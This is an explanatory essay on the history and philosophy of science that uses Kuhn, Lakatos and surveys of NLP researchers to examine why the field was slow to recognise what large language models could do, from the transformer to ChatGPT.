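# How established research programs delay recognition of new AI capabilities and risks

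## What an established research program is and how a delay can be measured

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, which is a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers. Developers train it on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Training changes the numbers, example by example, to improve the predictions, without anyone writing the rules of grammar into the program. People then use the model for many other tasks, such as translating, summarizing or writing software.

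LLMs came out of natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies computer systems for human language. Within about five years they had changed what most of the field does, and many of its researchers did not expect this. Their surprise is a recent example of an old problem in the history of science. A field may be slow to recognize something new because its researchers are attached to existing theories and careers, because they are being sensibly cautious, or because they made a mistake that everyone else made too. The cause matters because governments now rely on expert judgment about how dangerous AI systems could become.

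### NLP before and after large language models

Work on NLP dates back to the 1940s. For most of that time, researchers built separate systems for separate tasks, such as tagging words by part of speech, parsing sentences, picking out the names of people and places, and translating. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 NLP researchers for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, and the oldest of them remembered a small community in which a demonstration on a toy problem could make a researcher's reputation. Statistical methods, which learn patterns from collections of text, later displaced much of the work on hand-written rules. By 2017, neural networks had displaced much of the statistical work.

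Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems, arrived along with statistical methods. Many interviewees placed their rise in the late 1990s and early 2000s. One traced the climb in scores to the 1993 release of the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammar marked up. Another recalled that after 2001 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began to demand yearly scores from the people it funded. Some interviewees thought benchmarks had rid the field of elegant methods that did not work, while others thought they had deprived ideas that could not score well immediately, including neural networks, of support.

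In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's LLMs. Google's BERT, a transformer released in October 2018, broke records on many benchmarks. Sam Bowman, then at New York University, checked entries to a public leaderboard. He told Quanta Magazine for its oral history of the field that more and more of the results were "old or simple ideas scaled up". Scaling means improving a model by enlarging it and training it on more data with more computing power, while changing the method little. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in June 2020, was more than 100 times as large as its predecessor, and a user could teach it a new task in a few lines of plain language. ChatGPT followed on November 30, 2022.

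Scaling was an awkward kind of progress for researchers whose job was to invent methods. Some of the researchers Gururaja and colleagues interviewed described it as a reliable recipe that needed resources more than ideas, so they gave it low status. A minority found the results surprising enough to count as real exploration.

### Paradigms, research programs and Planck's principle

Discussions of such changes usually start with the historian Thomas Kuhn. In *The Route to Normal Science*, the second chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) defined normal science as "research firmly based upon one or more past scientific achievements" that a community accepts for a time as the basis for further work. Such an achievement is a paradigm if it is unprecedented enough to draw people away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve,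 as Newton's *Opticks* was. Researchers trained in the same paradigm share rules and standards, so they seldom argue about fundamentals and can get on with detailed work. The profession ignores those who will not adapt to a new paradigm. Kuhn's example is Nollet, the most influential researcher on electricity in continental Europe in the mid-eighteenth century, who, according to Benjamin Franklin, lived to see himself the last of his sect, apart from one pupil.

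Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, thought that Kuhn had made scientific change look like religious conversion. He preferred to speak of research programs, and of several competing at once. A research program is a line of work with shared core assumptions, methods and problems. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, divided the claims of a program into a "hard core", which its members have decided not to give up, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, which they adjust whenever a prediction fails. His illustration is an imaginary planet that strays from the path Newton's laws prescribe:

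- The Newtonian keeps the laws and proposes that a small unseen planet is pulling the first one off course.
- If no telescope can find the small planet, perhaps a cloud of cosmic dust hides it.
- If a satellite finds no dust, perhaps the theory behind the satellite's instruments is wrong.

The core survives all three failures. Lakatos considered such stubbornness reasonable as long as each adjustment predicts something new and some of those predictions come true. He called a program that meets this standard "progressive" and one that only explains away its failures after the event "degenerating". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* points out that even a degenerating program can recover. Refusing to abandon a core assumption after a bad result is ordinary scientific behavior, so it is harder to show that a field is dogmatic.

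An established, or incumbent, research program is the one that holds most of a field's posts, funds and reviewing power at a given time. In an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, Lakatos wrote that Kuhn's normal science is "nothing but a research programme that has achieved monopoly", and that complete monopolies have been rare and short. Which program is established also changes over time. Neural networks were once outside the mainstream of NLP, but some of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed already complained of a "deep learning monoculture".

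The physicist Max Planck took a bleaker view, known as Planck's principle, that new theories win by outliving their opponents rather than persuading them. Today in Science History prints his remark in German and English. In the English version, a new truth triumphs once the people who fought it are dead and "a new generation grows up that is familiar with it". The German is milder. Its verb, *pflegt*, means "tends to", so Planck was describing what usually happens. MacTutor, a history of mathematics site, quotes a second version from Planck's *Scientific Autobiography* that is also hedged, saying that an innovation "rarely" makes its way by converting its opponents. The principle is therefore a claim about proportions, which data on careers can test. Kuhn thought that older schools disappear partly because their members do convert.

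### Attention, belief and work

Recognition delay is the time between when adequate public evidence for a claim becomes available and when a field changes what it pays attention to, believes or works on. A field can make one of these changes years before another.

Researchers noticed GPT-3 almost at once. The linguist R. Thomas McCoy told Quanta Magazine that everyone had just read its 2020 paper and was gossiping about it. But Bowman recalled that, for a while, NLP researchers frowned on studies that were mainly about GPT-3, because it was a private product that people had to pay to use. Someone counting publications in 2021 might therefore have wrongly concluded that the field had not noticed the model.

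The best single measure of belief comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022), a survey of 327 active NLP authors, about 5% of those eligible. It ran in May and June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT. Only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques, with the resources that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. On average, respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree. Talk about scaling therefore substantially overstated how many researchers believed in it, and an observer who relied on that talk would have dated the change in belief too early.

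It also matters which belief a survey asks about. The statement on scaling was extreme, and a person could reject it and still think LLMs were very important. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps toward artificial general intelligence, a term respondents had to define for themselves.

Changes in what researchers work on leave the clearest record. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five leading AI conferences. Fewer than 340 papers a year had a language-model keyword through 2022, compared with 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. At ACL, the main NLP conference, the topic "large language models" grew from 5 papers in 2022 to 447 in 2025.

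The 447 papers are about a tenth of ACL's main-track papers that year. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of LLMs, used a language model to rate each paper's connection to LLMs and found that more than 75% of ACL papers were related to them by late 2024. The keyword count captures papers mainly about LLMs, while the rating also includes those that only touch on them. Both counts rise steeply from 2023, so the date of the change seems more certain than its size. But the keyword count may miss an earlier change. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, remembered many projects "dropped on the floor when BERT was released", and a paper about BERT might not have listed "language model" as a keyword.

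Where researchers publish is a weaker sign that they have changed their minds. In *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, Jurgens (2026) followed 4,181 established NLP authors. They published 76% to 80% of their papers at NLP venues until 2020, but only 63% by 2025, while the share at general machine-learning conferences rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31% in 2025. The shift was much the same at every career age. If it measured changes of mind, it would count against Planck's principle, but Jurgens attributes it more to a changing choice of venue than to a change of topic. He also estimates that a paper at a general machine-learning venue gets 75% to 118% more citations than it would have at an NLP one, which gives researchers a reason to move even if their views stay the same. The sample also leaves out about 1,200 authors who published nothing on NLP after 2020, a group that would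 include anyone who gave up rather than adapt.

Researchers can even change what they work on before they change their beliefs. Anna Rogers, a young postdoctoral researcher when BERT appeared, remembered her group deciding that they would have to work on it because it was the trend. "Who am I to say that the field is wrong?" she told Quanta Magazine. Her publications from those years would suggest prompt recognition, but she describes something closer to going along with the field.

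Teaching tends to change last. The January 2026 draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, introduced LLMs in chapter 7. The August 19 release moved much of that material into a new first chapter, so students now learn about LLMs from the start, like the new generation Planck described. The draft had no first chapter until then, so the date may reflect the writing schedule as much as any change of view.

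### When was the evidence adequate?

Measuring a delay requires a starting date, and most of the difficulty is in choosing it. If a field's work changed in 2023, for example, the length of the delay depends almost entirely on which earlier event one thinks should have been enough to prompt the change.

| Public evidence | Date | Time until the surge of papers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer paper | Summer 2017 | About six years |
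| BERT | October 2018 | About five years |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | About three years |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | Under a year |

The 2017 date seems too harsh. Christopher Potts, who chairs Stanford's linguistics department, thinks it would be very hard for anyone to tell from the transformer paper what effect it would have. The later dates are harder to choose between, because each event supported a different claim. BERT was good evidence that transformers beat earlier methods on the benchmarks of the day. GPT-3 showed that one model could do many tasks without separate training for each. In 2020, the claim that further scaling would keep improving models was still a forecast, and reasonable people could disagree about it.

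Hindsight makes these dates look more obvious than they were. Lakatos argued that scientists recognize an experiment as crucial only decades after it takes place, once a rival program has made good use of it. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, but they treated this as an unsolved problem within the theory. It came to be seen as a refutation when Einstein's theory explained it better. Thomas Young said in 1802 that his double-slit experiment had decided between the particle and wave theories of light, but physicists agreed only after Fresnel had developed the wave theory much further. Measuring the delay from 1802 would treat the question as settled before anyone could have been sure of the answer.

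Looking back only at delays also leaves out the cases where researchers were right to dismiss a new idea. McCoy recalled his research team dismissing transformers in 2017 as "clearly just a flash in the pan". They were wrong, but to judge whether such skepticism was a bad habit, one would need to know how many passing fads it had correctly dismissed. Khanbayov and Kurban give a rough idea of how often topics that look promising take off. They devised four warning signs in publication data, fixed the thresholds on papers from 2017 to 2021, and then checked which topics surged in 2023 to 2025. The signs caught 63% of the topics that surged, but only 27% of the topics they flagged did so, against a base rate of 13.5%. A researcher who switched fields at every signal would therefore usually have been wrong. An expert who reads the papers might do better than a count of them, but the result suggests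 that researchers who avoid chasing every fashion will recognize some real advances late.

One way to avoid hindsight bias is to use judgments that people wrote down beforehand. Scored forecasts are therefore stronger evidence than recollections, including those quoted here.

### Three rival explanations

A long delay, even a well-measured one, does not reveal its cause. Three explanations compete.

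**Investment in an older program.** Researchers had built theories, skills and reputations on methods that LLMs threatened to make obsolete, so they had reasons to discount the evidence. If this explains the delay, people with more to lose should have been slower to accept the evidence than equally informed people with less to lose.

AI has a history of failed promises and booms that ended badly, so researchers who remembered them could reasonably doubt the next boom. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, 30% expected an "NLP winter", a fall of at least half in funding and jobs, within ten years, and 62% expected one within thirty. These answers are consistent with a distrust of booms learned from experience, though Michael and colleagues note other possible explanations, such as an expectation that a few rich companies would take over the work. One of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees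 also said that earlier efforts at scale had brought "diminishing returns". This kind of caution should weaken as evidence comes in, regardless of what the researcher has at stake.

Perhaps almost nobody saw LLMs coming, whether or not they had a stake in a theory of language. Christopher Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said of ChatGPT, "I didn't predict it. I don't think anyone did." If outsiders' forecasts were as wrong as those of NLP professors, the professors' surprise doesn't need to be explained by their research program.

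All three could be partly true, even of the same person. They are also hard to separate, because a professor with thirty years in the field usually has the most invested in older methods and remembers the most broken promises. A finding that senior people were slower would fit either explanation.

A field can recognize a real danger too late or accept one that does not exist, and with AI risk both mistakes are harmful. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) draws on more than 100 experts to set out the evidence for governments. According to the report, as quoted in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, governments that act too early may lock in ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Researchers' investment in a position can push them toward either mistake. Someone known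 for exposing the limits of LLMs has a reason to doubt that they are dangerous, while someone whose funding depends on the danger has a reason to believe in it.

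## What language researchers expected before ChatGPT

Few NLP researchers published forecasts before ChatGPT, so the evidence of what they expected comes from memories, remarks in papers and one large survey. Most of the memories come from 19 current and former researchers whom Quanta Magazine interviewed for an oral history published in 2025. By then they knew what had happened, so the papers and the survey are a useful check on their memories.

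### The transformer, 2017

Earlier neural networks for language processed a sentence one word at a time. The transformer takes in all the words at once. Each of its layers calculates how much weight each word should give to the others, a mechanism called attention. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of its inventors, presented it to academics at a Google workshop in New York. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University remembered him "almost trolling a bit" as he emphasized how little the design drew on any knowledge of language and how well it worked anyway. People already felt that neural networks were taking over, and they pushed back; Pavlick said the main takeaway was "This is all just hacks."

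That complaint is about explanation, so someone could make it while admitting that the method worked. If Pavlick's colleagues made a mistake, it was assuming that a method without a theory behind it would not go far. Uszkoreit did not always put the matter so starkly. In Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* (2019), he compared the transformer's links between words to overlapping tree diagrams and traced the idea to linguistics.

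Ray Mooney, who directs the AI laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, led a reading group through the transformer paper. His doctoral student Nazneen Rajani remembered his reaction as "Meh", while the students thought they might be looking at a turning point. Rajani's explanation was that the concept of attention had been around for a while. Mooney already knew the parts, so their combination looked less new to him than it did to her. This is a more ordinary explanation than Planck's principle, which the split between the professor and his students also seems to fit.

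Mooney's own explanation has more to do with theory. He still thinks the transformer is "not conceptually the right model for how to process language". He said he had missed that a conceptually wrong model could do amazing things if trained on a lot of data. He has changed his mind about the results but kept his view of language, much as Lakatos would have expected.

Hindsight may have influenced Rajani's memory, since she went on to found an AI company. Many others misjudged the paper, including R. Thomas McCoy's research team, which considered working on transformers that summer and decided against it. Christopher Potts at Stanford overlooked the paper rather than dismissing it.

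### BERT, 2018

The evidence about BERT is better, because Quanta's 2019 article appeared before GPT-3 existed. In April 2018, Sam Bowman and his colleagues published GLUE, a benchmark of nine reading tasks. In one task, a system had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, for example whether a president who has just landed in Iraq for a week is abroad. The best systems scored 69 out of 100. Bowman's team wrote that "solving GLUE is beyond the capabilities of current models and methods".

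In June, OpenAI's first GPT model scored 72.8, and Bowman still assumed that human-level scores were a long way off. In October, BERT scored 80.5. "The general reaction in the field was incredulity," Bowman told Quanta Magazine. His team did not add a human score for comparison until February 2019, and a Microsoft system based on BERT beat it within a few months.

BERT did surprise Bowman's team, because they had underestimated what people could do with existing methods. Its main ingredients were attention, reading in both directions, and pretraining, which means training a network on a large amount of ordinary text before adapting it to a particular task. All three existed before BERT, but nobody had combined them so effectively.

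Some of the doubts about BERT were well founded. Two researchers in Taiwan tested it on a task in which the system picks the unstated premise that makes an argument work. BERT scored 77%, compared with 80% for untrained people. Suspicious of this result, the researchers looked for shortcuts in the data and found that choosing the premise containing the word "not" gave the right answer 61% of the time. After they removed such clues, BERT scored 53%, about the same as guessing. Tal Linzen, then at Johns Hopkins University, and his co-authors built a data set to detect when models were relying on similar shortcuts on GLUE. Bowman agreed that shortcuts helped BERT, but thought it had still "learned something substantial about language".

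These experiments showed that a high score could mislead, which was a good reason for caution, but they did not show how good the next model would be. Bowman recalled in 2025 that the background assumption had been that transformers would not get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs. This was the field's closest thing to a shared forecast, and GPT-3 refuted it in under two years. Bowman, who was checking the leaderboard entries, had come to doubt it earlier than most. Julian Michael also noticed that scaling was driving the scores, but said "I don't find this inherently interesting."

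Gururaja and colleagues counted citations in the ACL Anthology, the archive of the field's papers, and found that 46.7% of the papers from 2021 cited BERT, a pretrained transformer. Only two other papers had ever passed 20% in a single year: the ones that introduced the transformer (27% in 2021) and GloVe, an older method of representing words as numbers (21% in 2019). By 2021 pretrained transformers were the established program in the field's daily work, although citing BERT does not prove that a researcher used it, let alone believed in scaling.

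### GPT-3, 2020

Potts gave the most useful testimony about GPT-3, because he described a prediction and a test. Someone in his group had early access to the model, and Potts planned to ask it logic questions that he expected it to fail. He wanted to prove to his colleagues that it had memorized the things that impressed them and was only a "party trick". After trying more than once, he had to tell the group that it was "definitely much more than a party trick".

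In one sitting, Potts seems to have changed his beliefs about what the model could do. Whether it understood anything was a separate question. In October 2020 he asked in a blog post whether language models could ever achieve language understanding, and Luohan Academy's *Chris Potts* reports his later view that they are "on the road to true understanding".

Others were also impressed, but their reactions were more mixed. Yejin Choi, who studied common sense in AI systems, judged about two-thirds of the commonsense knowledge she got from GPT-3 to be good, compared with almost none from its predecessor. Rajani found that GPT-3 answered no when asked whether women should be allowed to vote, but she also found it "mind-boggling" how easily she could teach it a new task. Christopher Callison-Burch tried it on the subjects of his recent students' dissertations and was badly shaken.

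Public test scores were also evidence of what language models could do. A Winograd schema is a sentence in which the reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to, as in "the vase would not fit in the box because it was too tall". The AI researcher Oren Etzioni had joked that a machine that can't tell what "it" refers to is unlikely to take over the world. According to a December 2021 column in Quanta Magazine, GPT-3 got nearly 90% of one set of these sentences right in 2020, and by the time of the column other models were scoring about 97% on another set, roughly the human level.

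But few people could use the model at first, and reading about it was not the same. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, said it was like having a secret. He convinced people by showing them the model on his laptop. June 2020 is therefore a fair starting date for researchers with access but harsh for those who had only the paper and gossip. Private ownership limited access, and it also put some researchers off studying the model at all.

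### The survey of May and June 2022

By 2022, language researchers had been arguing for two years about whether a system trained only on text could grasp meaning. The favorite example was Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's imaginary octopus, which imitates human messages without understanding them. Michael and colleagues ran their survey partly to find out what people outside the debate thought.

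The survey targeted active researchers, defined as the 6,323 people with at least two papers at ACL venues in the previous three years. Of the 480 people who completed it, 327 belonged to this group. Respondents rated each statement on a four-point scale from "agree" to "disagree", with no neutral option, though they could say that a question was ill-posed or that they did not know enough to answer. They then guessed what share of the target group would agree, choosing one of five bands, each 20 percentage points wide.

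The survey's sample was lopsided. About 58% of respondents lived in the United States, compared with 35% of ACL members, and only 8% lived in the Asia-Pacific region, compared with 26% of members. About three-quarters of respondents followed NLP on Twitter, and 37% had heard of the survey there. Nearly three-quarters worked or studied at universities.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess |
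|---|---|---|
| Scaling existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| Some important problems will need explicit linguistic structure | 50% | 38% |
| Some important problems will need strong inductive biases designed by experts | 51% | 37% |
| At least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 will draw on linguistics or cognitive science | 61% | 42% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
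| NLP should draw more on neighboring sciences | 82% | 53% |

Explicit linguistic structure means things like grammar trees or lists of word senses that a system stores and uses directly. An inductive bias, such as a universal grammar, is an assumption built into a system that steers what it learns from data.

All six guesses were wrong in the same direction. A large majority of respondents were skeptical of scaling, but respondents expected the field to be split roughly in half. The gap between actual and predicted opinion on the first statement was the largest in the survey.

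Part of that gap may only reflect respondents' uncertainty. Someone with no idea what colleagues think will sensibly choose the middle band, which pulls the average guess toward 50% and, as Michael and colleagues acknowledged, could make a rare opinion look overestimated. This might explain much of the 47%, but it cannot explain the answers on linguistic structure, where the true figure was 50% and the average guess was 38%, or those on inductive biases. On both questions the guesses moved away from the middle, and respondents again thought the field was keener on scaling than it was.

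In the published version, presented at ACL in 2023, Michael and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that respondents may have imagined more industry researchers among their peers than answered the survey, and people associate scaling with industry. But Gururaja and colleagues found the same pattern in interviews they held between November 2022 and May 2023. Many interviewees described others as valuing scale, but few thought highly of it themselves as a research contribution.

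Support for scaling in 2022 was much smaller than people thought. This counts against one popular account of the delay, in which many researchers privately believed in scaling but kept quiet for fear of reviewers and hiring committees. If they had, support would have turned out to be larger than people thought. If anyone was keeping quiet, it was more likely the skeptics, since there were far more of them than their colleagues thought.

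The survey does not rule out pressure on the 17%, and it could not count people who had never joined the field. Bowman told Quanta that the industry researchers who did much of the early work on scaling had never had much to do with academic NLP, and that academics saw them as outsiders. Few of them would have had two recent ACL papers. The survey is therefore good evidence against a silenced majority inside NLP, but little evidence about whether the field had kept believers out.

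### How much of the skepticism was mistaken?

The 17% who agreed with the statement may understate how many researchers expected something very like ChatGPT, because on a strict reading someone could have expected it and still disagreed. The statement covered "any important real-world problem" and allowed only scaled-up versions of techniques that existed in 2022. A single problem that those techniques couldn't solve, or one necessary new idea, would make it false. Michael and colleagues noted in 2023 that the best models had gained from more data but also used newer methods, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to revise its answers according to written principles.

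The organizers deliberately worded the survey's statements strongly. In the forum post *Survey of NLP Researchers*, one of them explained that people who tested early versions had encouraged the team to use statements that sounded controversial. The four-point scale also forced people who were nearly undecided to pick a side.

The complaint about too much focus on scale isn't a forecast, because someone may think that scaling works and also that universities, which cannot afford it, should be doing something else. Respondents who made this complaint also tended to think that private firms had too much influence (a correlation of 0.43, where 1 would be perfect agreement). This was the strongest correlation between questions from different sections of the survey.

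The statement about 2030 is a proper forecast, but nobody can score it yet. To qualify, a system would have to take clear inspiration from specific results of the last 50 years. The organizers were surprised that 61% agreed, because as far as they could see, the most-cited systems of 2022 already failed this test. All those systems took from cognitive science was a rough notion of neurons, attention and tokens, which is much more than 50 years old. The belief that some important problems will need explicit linguistic structure has no deadline, so its holders can always say that the right problem hasn't come up yet. Still, the leading models since 2022 have done without such structure, which makes the belief considerably less plausible than it was.

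Loyalty to linguistic theory doesn't explain all the skepticism. If 83% rejected the scaling claim and only half thought linguistic structure necessary, then at least roughly a third of respondents must have rejected both claims. Some of them may have wanted other kinds of built-in knowledge, and others may have thought that the field was asking the wrong questions. Asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from, 33% of respondents chose better formulation of problems and tasks, making it the most popular answer, though only 12% had guessed that it would be.

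The data also don't show a split between senior researchers and newcomers. Michael and colleagues looked for correlations between respondents' opinions and their backgrounds. The ten strongest involved gender, country, minority status and whether people worked in industry or academia. For example, 65% of women thought linguistic structure was necessary, compared with 42% of men. Even these ten correlations were weak, and none involved seniority. There may be a weaker correlation with career stage, but a strong version of Planck's principle should have been visible.

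### ChatGPT, and what the field had underrated

Dugan read the survey at his first conference, a few months before ChatGPT came out. He was a young student with hardly any career to protect. He thought, "They sound like nutcases," about the people who believed that scaling would lead to general intelligence, and dismissed them.

EMNLP, another leading conference, met about a week after the launch. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI heard someone there ask whether it would be the last NLP conference. He said that many of the problems people were working on had disappeared in a day. McCoy pointed out that rivals often overtake a single project, whereas ChatGPT eliminated whole types of research.

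Linzen thought researchers had underrated language models' ability to follow instructions. He said in 2025 that five or ten years earlier, he would never have thought that a person could type a request into a language model and get back a continuation that did what they asked. NLP had separate systems for tasks such as translation and summarization, and its conferences, benchmarks and doctoral projects were divided the same way. A single model that took on all these tasks when asked threatened the way the whole field was organized.

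By 2022, at least one leading researcher expected language models to become general-purpose tools. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory and had been president of the ACL, published *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* that spring (Manning, 2022). He wrote that researchers had "surprisingly found" that the largest models could perform new tasks from a prompt alone. He expected a small number of large models to take over most information processing, and thought people might adapt them simply by giving instructions in ordinary language. These models would, he wrote, achieve the old goal of "one machine learning model doing many particular tasks". He also worried about how much power this would give the few groups able to build them.

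Manning was too cautious about how fast AI would progress and how well language models would reason. He thought people would get their first glimpses of a more general AI over the coming decade, but ChatGPT reached the public within the year. He also thought the models would probably remain limited and lack a human-level capacity for careful logical or causal reasoning. Later models do have that capacity, at least in logic.

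The basic idea was older still. Anna Rogers, who does not consider LLMs a paradigm shift, traced it back to around 2013, when researchers began training word representations on large collections of text in the hope that they would help with other tasks. On her view, the field had been pursuing this kind of transfer for a decade. It was right that transfer would work but badly underestimated how well.

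### Where each witness was late

Sorting the five main witnesses by attention, belief and work shows how differently people in one field can be late.

| Researcher | Attention | Belief | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlick | Heard an inventor of the transformer present it | Recalled a skeptical audience; gave no date for any change in her own view | Now studies LLMs |
| Mooney | Led a reading group on the 2017 paper | Unimpressed at first; now accepts the results but not the transformer as a model of language | Described no change |
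| Rajani | Read the paper in Mooney's group | Thought it a turning point at once | Moved to building chat models after ChatGPT |
| McCoy | His team discussed transformers in summer 2017 | The team dismissed them | The team left them alone |
| Potts | Missed the 2017 paper; tested GPT-3 early | Changed his mind about GPT-3 on testing it | Used to focus on classifying emotion in text, which he now calls peripheral |

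Only Potts was late in paying attention, by about three years counting from the transformer paper, but he may have been the quickest to change his mind once he had something to test. He did so soon after his first session with GPT-3. Rajani saw the point in 2017, but by her account her work changed course only after ChatGPT, when a manager phoned her. Her employer, Hugging Face, was dismissing part of its research team and telling the rest to build or refine large models.

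Mooney is the best candidate for a delay caused by theory, because the transformer conflicted with his view of how language works. McCoy's team seems instead to have made an ordinary bet against a popular approach and been wrong. Five recollections, all edited for publication, are not enough to establish which kind of delay was more common.

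## How a research program explains away contrary results

Ray Mooney came to accept what transformers could do but still thought they were the wrong model of language. These views are consistent, because a test result contradicts a theory only in combination with other assumptions, such as that the test was fair and measured what its makers intended. Someone who dislikes the result can drop one of those assumptions and keep the theory.

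### How the core assumption survives

Researchers who explain away contrary results from language models usually start by assuming that a system that only predicts text cannot acquire a general ability such as reasoning. In Lakatos's terms, this assumption belongs to the hard core. When a model passes a test of reasoning, they decide that something other than reasoning must have produced the score. That explanation becomes part of the protective belt, and the core assumption remains as secure as before.

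Most of these explanations are variations on a few themes:

- The model memorized the test. Benchmark questions and answers circulate online and can end up in the text a model trains on, which researchers call contamination.
- The test was too easy, or contained a shortcut, so a system could score well without the ability in question.
- Fluency is not understanding. The model produced the right words without grasping what they mean.

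Any of these explanations may be true. BERT's score on a test of identifying unstated premises did depend on a shortcut. Demanding a harder test after a system passes one can also be honest, because people often discover that a task requires less than they had assumed only when a machine succeeds at it.

Lakatos distinguished productive adjustments from empty ones by whether they led to new predictions that came true. He judged a whole series of adjustments this way, since almost any single one can look reasonable.

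The claim that a model memorized the test leads to a new prediction that its score will drop on questions written after its training ended. The claim that the test was too easy implies that the model will fail a harder version. Christopher Potts tested the memorization claim when he tried to expose GPT-3, and he gave up the claim when the model passed.

The claim that "fluency is not understanding" predicts nothing until someone specifies what a system without understanding will be unable to do. *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (University of Sydney, January 2026) described LLMs as systems that "don't really learn" and have "nothing underneath" their language. The title refers to low scores on a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, but someone could still describe a model this way if it answered every question correctly.

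### An illustration with numbers

Such explanations can greatly affect what people believe, even if nobody reasons badly. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers.

Two readers each give a 5% chance that a new method is general, meaning that it will work on a wide range of tasks. A model built with it then passes a test. Both readers think a general method would have an 80% chance of passing. The first thinks a method that isn't general would have a 10% chance. The second suspects the test was in the training data, and so puts that chance at 60%.

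Bayes' rule says how far each should move. Multiply the odds before the test by the ratio of the two probabilities:

odds after = odds before × (probability of a pass if general ÷ probability of a pass if not)

Both readers start at a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19. The first reader's likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8, which raises the odds to 8 to 19, or 30%. The second reader's is 0.8 ÷ 0.6 = 1.33, which raises the chance only to 6.6%. If further tests are independent and each reader treats them like the first, their estimates diverge widely.

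| Tests passed | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 30% | 6.6% |
| 2 | 77% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 96% | 11% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 14% |

The second reader would need to see eleven passes before thinking the method is more likely than not to be general. Both readers have seen the same evidence and applied the same rule correctly. They differ in only one number, so they should argue about where the 0.6 came from.

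Suppose the model also passes a new test written after its training ended. Memorization can't explain this pass, so the second reader should go back to 0.1, which raises their belief from 14% to 57%. If they instead decide that the new test must have been too easy and use 0.6 again, their belief rises only to 18%. Lakatos called this pattern, in which each contrary result gets a new excuse, degenerating.

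The first reader's 99.5% is also fragile, because it assumes the tests are independent. If a method that isn't general had even a one-in-ten chance of passing all four because the tests had leaked together, the first reader should be at about 18% after four passes. A single flaw shared by all the tests could therefore remove most of the evidence an impressive record seems to provide, so it makes sense to look for one.

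Enthusiasts can explain away failures in the same way. If the first reader, who thinks there is a 30% chance that the method is general, saw the model fail the next test, that estimate should fall to about 9%. But if the reader blames the wording of the questions and decides that even a general method would have failed them 80% of the time, the estimate falls only to 27%.

### The octopus argument

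Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Quanta Magazine that she kept having the same argument on Twitter with people who insisted that LLMs understand language. The computational linguist Alexander Koller suggested settling it with a peer-reviewed paper. Their paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), is the best-known argument that fluency is not understanding. It won an award at that year's ACL conference, but Bender said it "did not put an end to" the dispute. Four years later, *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) discussed how to teach the debate to students.

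The argument runs as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between a piece of language and something outside language, namely what the speaker intends to communicate.
2. A language model trains only on form, which means the strings of characters themselves.
3. Form alone does not reveal what it relates to outside language.
4. A system that trains only on form therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

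The octopus story is meant to make the third step convincing. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, which has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, and when the other islander describes a homemade coconut catapult, vague praise is enough. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to fight it off with a few sticks, the octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are and has no useful advice.

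Julian Michael, who later helped run the survey of NLP researchers, replied that summer in *To Dissect an Octopus*, a paper-length blog post. He objected that the argument doesn't establish the limit on language models that it seems to. Bender read a draft at his request and corrected some of his misunderstandings. Michael told Quanta that he was still "eviscerating", though "with a smile on my face".

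The third step is the most doubtful. People write about a world that contains bears, so their writing reflects how that world works. A system will predict accounts of bear attacks better if it somehow keeps track of what works against bears, even if it has never encountered one. The octopus was also at an unfair disadvantage because it had overheard only two people, while a language model is trained on the writing of millions, including some who give advice about bears.

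Bender and Koller could answer that tracking such regularities still isn't meaning, since meaning by definition involves something outside the text. The argument would then no longer rule out any observable performance, only the description of that performance as understanding.

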